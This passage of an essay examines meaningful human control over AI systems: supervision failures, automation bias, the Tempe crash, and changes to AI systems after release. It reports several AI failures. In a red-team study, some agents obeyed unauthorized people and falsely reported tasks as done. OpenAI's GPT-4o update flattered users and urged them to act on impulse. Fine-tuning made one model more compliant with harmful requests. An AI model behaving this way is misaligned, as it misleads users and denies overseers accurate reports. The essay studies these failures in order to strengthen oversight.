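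Veluwenkamp's reading seems to give the wrong result for the commander, though. Her weapon doesn't track the reasons she ought to have, so on this reading it isn't under meaningful human control. But she is obviously culpable, and the concept was meant to identify the control that makes people responsible.

This problem may disappear if we apply the test to the commander and the weapon together. The commander can respond to the laws of war even though the weapon can't. If she had cared about the law, she wouldn't have launched the weapon, and the civilians would be alive. Up to the launch, the combined mechanism could respond to the right reasons, and she ignored them. Fischer and Ravizza would explain the guilt of an ordinary murderer in the same way, because he could have responded to the reasons against killing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also count human operators as part of the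 system whose behaviour should vary with moral reasons, so their theory allows this answer.

Veluwenkamp raises a second difficulty. Some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold that normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, or reasons for everybody. If a child's suffering gives the doctor, the engineer and a stranger the same reason to prevent it, a system that responds to that reason isn't responding to any particular person's reason. Tracking then can't help to show who is responsible, so Veluwenkamp concludes that the theory is incompatible with such views if tracking is supposed to do this.

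Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with people's roles. A research supervisor has a duty to make time for her students that a stranger doesn't have, even if everyone has some reason to want students to do well. So a system that protects her time for students tracks her reasons in particular. They admit that this limits the theory to cases where somebody has such a role.

The reply works reasonably well for doctors, employers and supervisors, whose duties are fairly clear. It is less convincing for developers of a new kind of product, because people still disagree about what their role requires. It might be simpler to give up the idea that tracking identifies the responsible person. We would then use tracking to judge whether a system responds to the reasons that matter, and tracing to determine who has to answer for it. The theory would be less unified, but a consequentialist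 could accept it.

### Whether one person who understands is enough

For a complex system, it may be hard to find one person who meets the tracing condition. Some writers on weapons, such as Roorda, think that commanders keep enough control by following NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require someone to be near the machine or to approve each attack. But they doubt that commanders really understand what they are approving, and a rule that makes commanders responsible doesn't give them that understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether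 the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

In another way, the condition is very easy to meet. A single engineer who understands the X-ray software and her responsibility for it would be enough, even if her managers ignore her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can't want this, since they also say that tracing should ensure there are people able and motivated to prevent harm. Calvert's version is better here because it explicitly requires the people concerned to be able to act.

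Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, go further by asking everyone who makes a morally significant decision about a system's design, deployment or use to show that they understand its effects. They also want explicit links from what the system does to the decisions behind it. They acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original condition. Their approach fits the way organisations work, since the person who chooses the training data and the person who buys the product rarely know each other. But people who each understand their own decision may still miss a danger that arises from the combination, so somebody also needs to understand the system as a whole.

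### The charge of vagueness

Some critics think the concept is too vague to use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list complaints that it is ill-defined, that it ignores the circumstances in which people operate machines, and that it gives designers no concrete guidance. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, write that there is still no universally accepted definition, and that governments and scholars who support the idea disagree about how to put it into practice.

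Some of this vagueness is fairly harmless. Nobody can say exactly how reliably a system must respond to reasons, but courts decide negligence cases without an exact measure of reasonable care. Uncertainty about who is supposed to control what is more serious. An employer might claim that a hiring tool is under human control because a manager sets the pass mark. An applicant might say that it isn't, because she can't find out why it rejected her or correct a mistake. Both could be right, because they are talking about different people and different decisions. Anyone who claims that a system is under meaningful human control should therefore say who controls it, which of its decisions they control, and whose reasons it is supposed to follow.

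One critic, Cummings, would prefer "meaningful human certification". As Calvert reports her argument, people make mistakes when they work with automated systems, and machines are better at some tasks, so certifying that a machine is good enough for a task makes more sense than insisting on human control. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, with the certifier as one of the people to whom a system's behaviour can be traced back. This seems right, but a certifier has to know what to test for, and Calvert notes that engineers still lack established methods for testing such systems rigorously.

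### Four properties and a hiring tool

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make tracking and tracing usable for designers. They propose four properties that a system should have and apply them to a hypothetical hiring tool.

Applicants record video answers to the employer's questions. The software analyses their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and scores them for traits such as creativity, conscientiousness and willingness to learn. Its developers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and on their annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software automatically lists the applicants who go through to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation. The employer likes the software because it saves the cost of extra screening staff, and hopes it will make the workforce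 more diverse.

The first property is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Engineers who build self-driving cars already define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself, such as certain kinds of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to add moral limits to the technical ones. For example, a hammer *can* injure someone, but it *ought* to be used only on nails. Everybody knows this about hammers, but someone has to work out the moral limits for an AI system and write them down.

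For the hiring tool, the designers would need to ask employers and applicants what matters to them. Employers may want to reduce discrimination or consider more people, while applicants may want some say in how they present themselves. Asking them would probably reveal early on that software trained on the current staff and their reviews learns what successful people at the company already look and sound like, so it may well reject the people who would make the company more diverse. The tool may be tracking resemblance to existing employees instead of ability, as in the earlier example of the snow behind the wolves. The designers might decide to leave out facial expressions, or conclude that nobody should use such a tool for this purpose, an outcome Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly allow.

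Writing down a limit doesn't enforce it, but some limits can be built into technology. Aircraft have systems that stop pilots from flying outside safe limits, and software can keep a drone out of a forbidden area. Moral limits are harder to program because they are vague and people disagree about them, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people, not the software, to decide when a system may depart from those limits.

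The second property is that people and software have *compatible representations* of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. If a driver assumes the car is steering while the car's software is set to leave the steering to her, nobody is steering. In hiring, words like "creativity" and "teamwork" cause trouble because they mean different things in different jobs. A manager who sees a high score for conscientiousness may think the applicant will check her work carefully, but the score means that the applicant's face, words and voice resemble those of people who got good reviews. An explanation in terms of the job could reveal the mismatch, but only if the score had something to do with the job.

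The third property is that the relevant people have enough *ability and authority* to act on their responsibility. Ability covers skill and knowledge as well as tools and time, and authority is what a person is permitted to control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule from Flemisch and other researchers on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A person should have authority only over tasks she is able to do, and be responsible only for tasks she has authority over. (The paper reverses ability and authority at one point, evidently by mistake.) Machines can have ability and authority, but in this scheme only people can be responsible. So some engineer, manager or user has to answer for whatever the software is able and allowed to do.

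The hiring manager has the authority to change the pass mark and choose whom to hire. But the software gives no reasons for its scores, so she can't judge whether they are right, and she never sees the people it rejects. So her ability falls short of her authority. If the company holds her responsible for an unfair rejection, it holds her responsible for something she couldn't have noticed. Drivers who must supervise a self-driving car can be in a similar position, since they may formally have the final say but too little attention or practice to use it.

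An employer could abuse the rule by keeping its managers ignorant and then claiming that nobody there had the ability to be responsible. Tracing applies here as it does to the drunk driver. The employer had the ability and authority to decide otherwise when it chose a tool that gives no reasons and got rid of the people who used to read applications, so it is responsible for that choice even if the manager isn't responsible for a particular score. The better remedy is usually to increase the manager's ability, for example by giving her the reasons for each score, a sample of rejected applications and enough time to look at them.

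The fourth property is that *explicit links* connect the software's actions to human decisions. Someone who makes a morally significant decision should know at the time that she is responsible for it. When the system causes an outcome, it should be easy to find the decisions that led to it. If an applicant complains, the records should show who set the pass mark, who chose the training interviews and who decided to analyse faces, along with the reasons each gave.

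Such records would help a lot, but they don't show that the people who made the decisions understood what they were deciding. An engineer can tick a box saying she has considered the ethical implications without having considered them. It can also be hard to tell which decision caused a rejection, because the score depends on all of them together.

The hiring tool does badly on all four properties. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a system that completely lacks any one of them isn't under meaningful human control. They don't say how much of each is enough, which they think depends on the situation. The properties are proposals that came out of brainstorming by researchers from several disciplines, and the paper doesn't test whether tools that have them treat people better. But they weaken the charge of vagueness, because an employer who checked this tool against them would find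 several specific problems.

### Putting the conditions into practice

More recent work has tried to include more people among those whose control counts. Calvert's framework starts with the machine and its user, then extends to remote supervisors, and finally to designers, trainers, regulators and society in general. For each group, it examines how they can influence the machine and whether they know enough to do so. In earlier work on automated driving, Calvert and colleagues had used this kind of analysis to score how much meaningful control each person involved can exercise.

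Calvert also describes two ways control can improve while a system is in use. People at a distance can deliberately change the system or the user's role, for example when a manufacturer sends a software update or a regulator requires more training. The user and the machine can also learn from experience, though Calvert is a little too optimistic about this, since a user may learn bad habits and a machine may learn the wrong lesson.

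The framework is more helpful on tracing than on tracking. A hospital can use it to identify whom to ask about its X-ray software and what those people should be able to do. Calvert leaves the technical side of tracking, how to build software that responds to human reasons, outside the paper's scope. That is understandable in a framework meant for every kind of machine, but a hospital could fill in the whole chart without discovering that its software was responding to the scanner rather than to signs of disease.

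### Extending the conditions to AI agents

Baum and colleagues apply the tracking condition to AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining requests across dozens of messages an hour. Having to approve every action would defeat the agent's purpose, but if she only looked at overall patterns occasionally, she might not discover a problem until after the harm was done.

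Suppose the agent declines several meetings in a week, each for a sensible reason, such as a scheduling conflict or a topic that seemed unimportant. Most of the people it turns down are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The group leader thinks that supervising students is one of the most important parts of her job, and she would be dismayed to see this pattern. The agent followed her near reasons each time but failed to follow a distant one, her commitment to supervising students.

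Baum and colleagues propose that the group leader write a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. It states the agent's purposes and which come first when they conflict, what the agent may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. Training can make the agent more responsive to the agenda. Restrictions inside the agent can block certain tools, and monitoring software outside it can raise an alarm. The group leader then reviews what the agent has done over a period and revises the agenda. She may not realise how much she cares about students' requests until she sees the agent refusing them.

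This applies tracking to the agenda instead of the reason, so if she changed the agenda, the agent's behaviour would have to change with it. Baum and colleagues add three requirements. The agenda has to preserve the structure of reasons, including their exceptions. For example, the agent may normally decline unexpected requests from journalists, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. A person has to be able to read the records, so a million justifications that only a computer can process are not enough. Her revisions also have to take effect quickly, without retraining the agent each time.

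Baum and colleagues say that if nobody can build high-risk agents that meet these requirements, organisations should wait before deploying them. They cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked working agents to find their weaknesses and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who had no right to instruct them, and some reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. False reports are especially damaging to this proposal because the group leader no longer watches each action and relies on checking afterwards. She needs records that don't depend on the agent's reports, such as the mail server's log of what the agent sent.

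She also can't make the agent follow the agenda alone. She has the authority to write "always make time for my students", but whether the agent follows that instruction depends largely on how its developer built it. By the rule about ability, authority and responsibility, she shouldn't bear the whole responsibility if it doesn't. Baum and colleagues accept that the developer has a separate duty to supply an agent that people can oversee.

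## Why a human supervisor may lack control

Organisations often respond to the demand for human control by appointing someone to watch the system, such as a safety driver behind the wheel or a doctor who confirms the software's findings. Whether that person has any control depends on what she can notice and do in the time she has. Researchers have begun to measure this, with mostly discouraging results.

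### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, which laws and company policies often treat as the same thing. *Control* means shaping or stopping what a system does, before or while it acts. *Oversight* mostly means reviewing what it has done and being able to demand a correction. A doctor who can change the X-ray software's finding before it reaches the patient has control. A hospital committee that compares last month's findings with later diagnoses exercises oversight. If the software missed a broken wrist, the committee would find out too late to help that patient, but it could still get the software withdrawn.

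Control and review sometimes overlap. An inspector who throws out faulty products at the end of a factory line controls what customers receive, but she only reviews what the machines have made. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, as long as the factory specifies which risk she is there to prevent and how she prevents it.

Control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge quickly enough. A car's fuel injector works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers fix its limits beforehand, which they can do because they know the conditions it will meet. Even with enough time, a supervisor may be unable to judge a system's work. When a language model rewrites part of a large program, a programmer can look at every change and still not know what the changes will do.

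Oversight allows more time, but it works only if someone can detect the failure, and some harms can't be undone. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment the next day can often get the money back, but nobody can reverse a fatal crash.

Human supervision can also fail when people change how they use a system. A self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain has no supervisor when its only passengers are children. Manheim and Homewood therefore want the developer or deployer to argue, for each risk, that its supervision is good enough, and they don't accept the presence of a person as an argument.

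### What drivers feel and what they do

In a partly automated car, the driver has to watch the road and take over when the automation fails, but drivers may not know whether they can do this.

In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who had used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. They looked for passages where drivers mentioned braking, accelerating or lanes together with safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had tracked the driver's reasons, which here meant doing what the driver wanted at that moment.

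Drivers mostly felt safe when the car did this, but in 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe, it had done something else. One driver felt safe because he kept his foot near the accelerator and could override any sudden braking. Another was impressed that the car kept choosing lanes that didn't look faster but turned out to be, and had started to assume that its choices were better than their own. Both said they felt safe, so we can't tell from that feeling which of them had more control.

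In all 37 passages about feeling unsafe, the car hadn't done what the driver wanted. This finding is of limited value because calling a manoeuvre unsafe already implies wanting a different one. The drivers had also joined a test programme and answered a call on social media, so they may have liked the technology more than most drivers do. Interviews can't show whether anyone would have reacted in time.

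In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured drivers' feelings and reactions. In a simulator, 24 drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In each of eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it hadn't detected him, and only the driver could prevent the crash. In half the trials, the driver and the automation both pushed on the steering wheel throughout. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel hard enough to take over.

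Drivers reacted faster and stayed further from a collision when they shared the wheel. After each trial, they rated how much in control they felt from 1 to 10. George and colleagues expected drivers who felt more in control to react faster, but a stronger feeling of control went with slower reactions. Drivers sharing the wheel, however, tended both to feel more in control and to react faster, which counts against complacency as the explanation. Late reactions may instead have made drivers feel more in control because they require bigger corrections.

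The researchers predicted fifteen links between what drivers felt and how they drove, but found only one. Drivers felt that the car understood them better when it pushed less against their steering, although it understood nothing about them and was following a recorded path.

George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary, because all the drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from the community around one university. The drivers also knew the automation might fail, and it failed in every trial, about every two minutes. A driver whose car hasn't made a serious mistake in six months is probably much less alert than they were. But the experiment is still a good reason not to accept a questionnaire as proof that drivers have control.

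### Following a machine's mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. It can make people follow bad advice, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Most of the experiments below test only whether people follow bad advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Experience helped, but even among very experienced radiologists the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

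The experiment did not use a real AI product, and a hospital would presumably soon stop using one that was wrong on 12 out of 40 mammograms. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. Readers might trust a more accurate product even more, and so miss its rare mistakes more often.

People without special training behave similarly. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and access to a chatbot secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the baseline when the chatbot was right and fell 15 points below it when it was wrong. In one experiment with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. However, these people were using the chatbot for help, and nobody had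 asked them to supervise it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers a task much closer to supervision. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was right. Some also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The extra work led these workers to reject fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer.

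The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31 per cent of those that took an understanding of the rules for counting emissions to recognise. This is a problem for human review, because another program can catch simple slips, and companies employ people mainly to catch the mistakes that take understanding. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, although this comparison covers only those who had answered an earlier survey.

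People don't always defer to machines, however. In a study for the European Commission, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that they were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but EU Policy Lab (2024) had reported that they largely ignored the advice of both. On that earlier account, they weren't especially gullible, but they still failed as a safeguard, because a supervisor has to rely on the machine when it is right as well as overrule it when it is wrong.

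The size of automation bias varies a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, reports a bias of 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Most experiments last about an hour, so they can miss changes in habits that happen over months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits.

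*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes much of the evidence for coming from artificial checking tasks. The experiments show that a competent person can miss errors even when catching them is her only job, but they don't show how often doctors in a particular hospital will miss them.

### When a person makes the result worse

Even a supervisor who sometimes fails might be worth having if she improves the result on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

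*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

so that a *g* of 0.5 means that one group did better by half of the typical spread between individual results.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a supervisor who approves or rejects usually does.

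People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81 per cent on birds alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. On hotel reviews they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with help, still below the AI's 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

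Their experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most didn't involve generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed this second comparison. AI agents did most of the work of selecting the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain unnoticed errors.

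The people in these experiments had some control. In more than 95 per cent of the earlier systems, a person made the final decision, and people can lower accuracy by using their control badly. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for some supervisors. A safety driver who brakes unnecessarily once a week but prevents one death a year is well worth having. But the meta-analyses do show that adding a person to a good system does not automatically make it better.

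### The death in Tempe and the moral crumple zone

One night in March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes. It alerted its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. Nobody can avoid a crash in that time, so Vasquez could have prevented it only if she had already been watching the road.

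The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road. An attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg in time.

The board also found many faults in the car. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her and never predicted her path correctly. The software's designers hadn't provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally identified the danger, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer.

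The company had also made the operator's job harder by cutting the number of people in each car from two to one. Its cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The board blamed an inadequate safety culture for these failures and criticised Arizona for supervising the tests too loosely.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

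The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this pattern a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

The Tempe case fits this description only partly, because Vasquez did have some control. She could have braked if she had been watching, and she chose to look at her phone. Tracing responsibility for the crash leads back to her phone use, but also to the people who removed the second operator, delayed the braking and neglected the recordings. They could reasonably have foreseen that someone sitting alone in a car for hours with almost nothing to do would stop paying attention. Vasquez can deserve some blame and still be a crumple zone, because she can receive much more than her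 share of it.

In criminal law, it is easier to prove that one person was looking at a phone than that a company's decisions together amounted to a crime. That may explain the prosecutor's decision about Uber. For the same reason, a company might find a human supervisor convenient even if she prevents few accidents.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green thinks that the law can create this problem. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies under which officials are supposed to supervise software that helps decide, for example, who gets bail or benefits. Green argues that people mostly can't supervise software in the way these policies require. A promise of human oversight then makes a flawed system look safe, and governments adopt tools that they should reject. When one of these tools does harm, the agency and the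 vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

The experiments on automation bias support Green's premise about human abilities, but less uniformly than the argument needs, since people do improve on the machine at some tasks. It is harder to test whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems, because we would have to know what governments would have done without the rules. Some might have bought the same software and used it with no human check. The claim about blame doesn't depend on this, because a rule that makes an official responsible for errors she can't detect is unfair to her even if the government would have bought the software anyway.

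Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI rules, similarly argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. The burden of proof belongs with the agency and the vendor, because they can run such tests and the official overseeing the algorithm usually can't.

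### What supervisors need and who can supply it

Defenders of oversight can reply that the supervisors who failed usually lacked something that others could have given them, such as time, information, training or authority. Some of the evidence supports this. Drivers reacted faster when the design kept their hands on the wheel. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 participants, a small payment for correct answers together with immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20 to 42 per cent. That is a large improvement, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers, and few real supervisors learn immediately whether they were right; a doctor who sends a patient home, for example, may never hear about a missed fracture.

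*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective supervisor needs access to the relevant facts, enough self-control and the right intentions for the job. It also argues that she is effective exactly when she is morally responsible and has those intentions. If this is right, a company that doesn't give its supervisor what she needs to be effective can't consistently hold her responsible. The same conclusion follows from the rule that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority or ability.

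The supervisor can provide very little of what she needs for control herself. She can put away her phone, say when she is tired and refuse to sign off on cases she hasn't read. How much time she has to respond depends partly on the developer, who decides how early the system warns her and whether it slows down or stops while it waits for an answer. It also depends on the deployer, who decides how many cases she must get through in an hour.

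Much of the information a supervisor needs can come only from the developer, who knows what data the system was trained on, where it did badly in tests and the confidence level of its output in a particular case. The deployer must provide the rest, especially what happened to the patients or applicants afterwards.

Training requires both the developer and the hospital. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends practising on cases in which the system is known to be wrong. The developer is best placed to collect these cases, but the hospital must give its doctors enough time to study them. General instruction about AI may not be enough. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which introduces a series of studies on doctors and language models, warns that doctors remain vulnerable to automation bias when the model errs.

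A supervisor's authority depends on the developer, who has to build an override that works, and on the deployer, who has to let people use it. A doctor who may formally reject any finding has less authority in practice if her manager reprimands her for slowing down the queue. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds that poor working conditions can reduce a supervisor's motivation and attention. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) likewise divides the causes of automation bias between the developer, who controls the design, and the deployer, who controls the organisation and circumstances in which people use the system. EU law reflects this division only in part.

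None of the experiments described here gave supervisors all four things at once, so the reply to Green is plausible but unproven. In some cases it fails. Training could not have let Vasquez respond to a warning that came 0.2 seconds before impact. And if a machine is much better than people at a task, they may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. In such cases, control belongs to the people who decide beforehand how fast the system may act, where it may operate and whether to use it at all.

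Even when supervision works, someone has to maintain it. A doctor who has learned that the X-ray software is weak on wrists will check wrists carefully. If the developer then sends an update that fixes this weakness but makes the software worse on ankles, she will still focus on wrists, as she was trained to, when she should focus on ankles.

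## How AI systems change after release

When an update leaves a doctor checking the wrong bones, someone chose to make that update and could have told her about it. AI systems can also change without anyone deciding to change them, sometimes while the software itself stays the same.

### What can change and who can see it

| Change | Who causes it | Who is best placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The developer | The developer; the deployer only if someone tells it or it runs its own tests |
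| Learning in use | The developer, who allows it, and the users whose data the system learns from | The developer, if it receives records |
| Fine-tuning by others | A deployer or another company | Whoever does the fine-tuning |
| New tools, memory or instructions | The developer, the deployer or a user | Whoever adds them |
| Drift in the data | Often nobody who works on the system | The deployer |
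| People adapting to the system | Operators and affected people | The deployer, if it watches how people work |
| New uses | Deployers and users | The users |
| Changes in values | Society at large | Affected people, and anyone who asks them |

Suppose the X-ray software meets both conditions for meaningful control at release. It responds to broken bones (tracking), and its chief engineer understands its limits and knows that she has to answer for them (tracing). An update could make the software respond to the brightness of the image instead, and so could learning from doctors' mistaken corrections during use. Tracking would then fail, and tracing would fail too if the engineer's knowledge went out of date.

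*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. If the hospital fine-tunes the software on its own X-rays, the engineer no longer knows exactly what it does, and the hospital may not know enough about the original software to predict the side effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on harmful advice made it behave more selfishly and comply more often with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on correct advice had a much smaller effect. Only some kinds of behaviour changed, so a single overall score would not have shown the problem.

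A model can also stay the same while the program around it changes. Most chatbots receive a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that users usually can't see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that system prompts are easy to modify, so basic features of a chatbot's behaviour can change often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents that year in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, attributed two to rogue employees and one to a bad update. New tools can matter even more. If an agent that could only read email is then allowed to send it, mistakes that used to be harmless may reach other people.

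*Drift* is a change in the data a system receives, or in what those data mean, that makes its earlier test results a poor guide to its current performance. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives an example of each. New laboratory instruments can shift the values the software receives, and new treatment guidelines can change how those values relate to patient outcomes. The staff who install the instruments may not know that any software depends on them. In interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, people who work with medical AI commonly reported problems of this kind.

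People adapt to a system as well. Doctors who have seen the software get a hundred wrists right may look less closely at the next one. Applicants who hear that a hiring tool scores facial expressions may practise smiling, which makes their smiles even worse evidence of how well they would do the job. A new use can also break tracking by itself, as when doctors start using the X-ray software on children.

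### Control at a particular time

Meaningful human control isn't a fixed property of a machine, like its weight. It is a relation between a system and certain people, and a full statement of it would read:

At time *t*, people *P* have meaningful control over system *S*, in setting *E* and for use *U*, with respect to reasons *R*.

People who have meaningful control over an AI system in January may no longer have it in June, because the other things that control depends on may have changed. A demonstration that people had control at release therefore shows that they have it now only if nothing relevant has changed since, or if the changes made no difference. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give a reason to doubt that anyone can know in advance that either condition will hold. AI systems operate in an open world, so nobody can predict precisely how people and software together will behave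 over time.

A test becomes weaker evidence of human control as the system and the conditions of its use change. A test from last week, on the same version and similar patients, is good evidence, but even an excellent test from five years and twenty updates ago is very poor evidence. It doesn't follow that control itself disappears over time. People can also gain control that they lacked at release, for example when a developer fixes a fault or a hospital trains its staff.

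### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, a chatbot used by about 500 million people each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

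OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

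OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results and user data were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision.

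The user trial was a weak safeguard because it had much the same flaw as the training. If people tend to reward flattery with a thumbs-up, counting how many like the new version won't reveal that it flatters them. In terms of tracking, the model responded more to what users wanted to hear and less to their other reasons for asking.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, watched how people used it for two days, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it could still observe and change the model, and because it had a specific standard to compare the behaviour with. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety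 researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

A new use of ChatGPT made the problem worse. OpenAI wrote that people had started asking it for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery in an answer about a spreadsheet is mostly annoying, but it can harm someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. OpenAI had also expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so most people who relied on ChatGPT had no reason to be more careful that weekend.

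### Changes that customers can't see

Businesses that build on a language model usually reach it through an *endpoint*, an online address where their software sends requests. With ordinary software, a company can test a new version before adopting it. But *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that the provider may change the model, its safety rules or the computers that run it while the endpoint stays the same. A customer's program may then become less accurate, get refusals instead of answers, or receive answers in a format it can't process.

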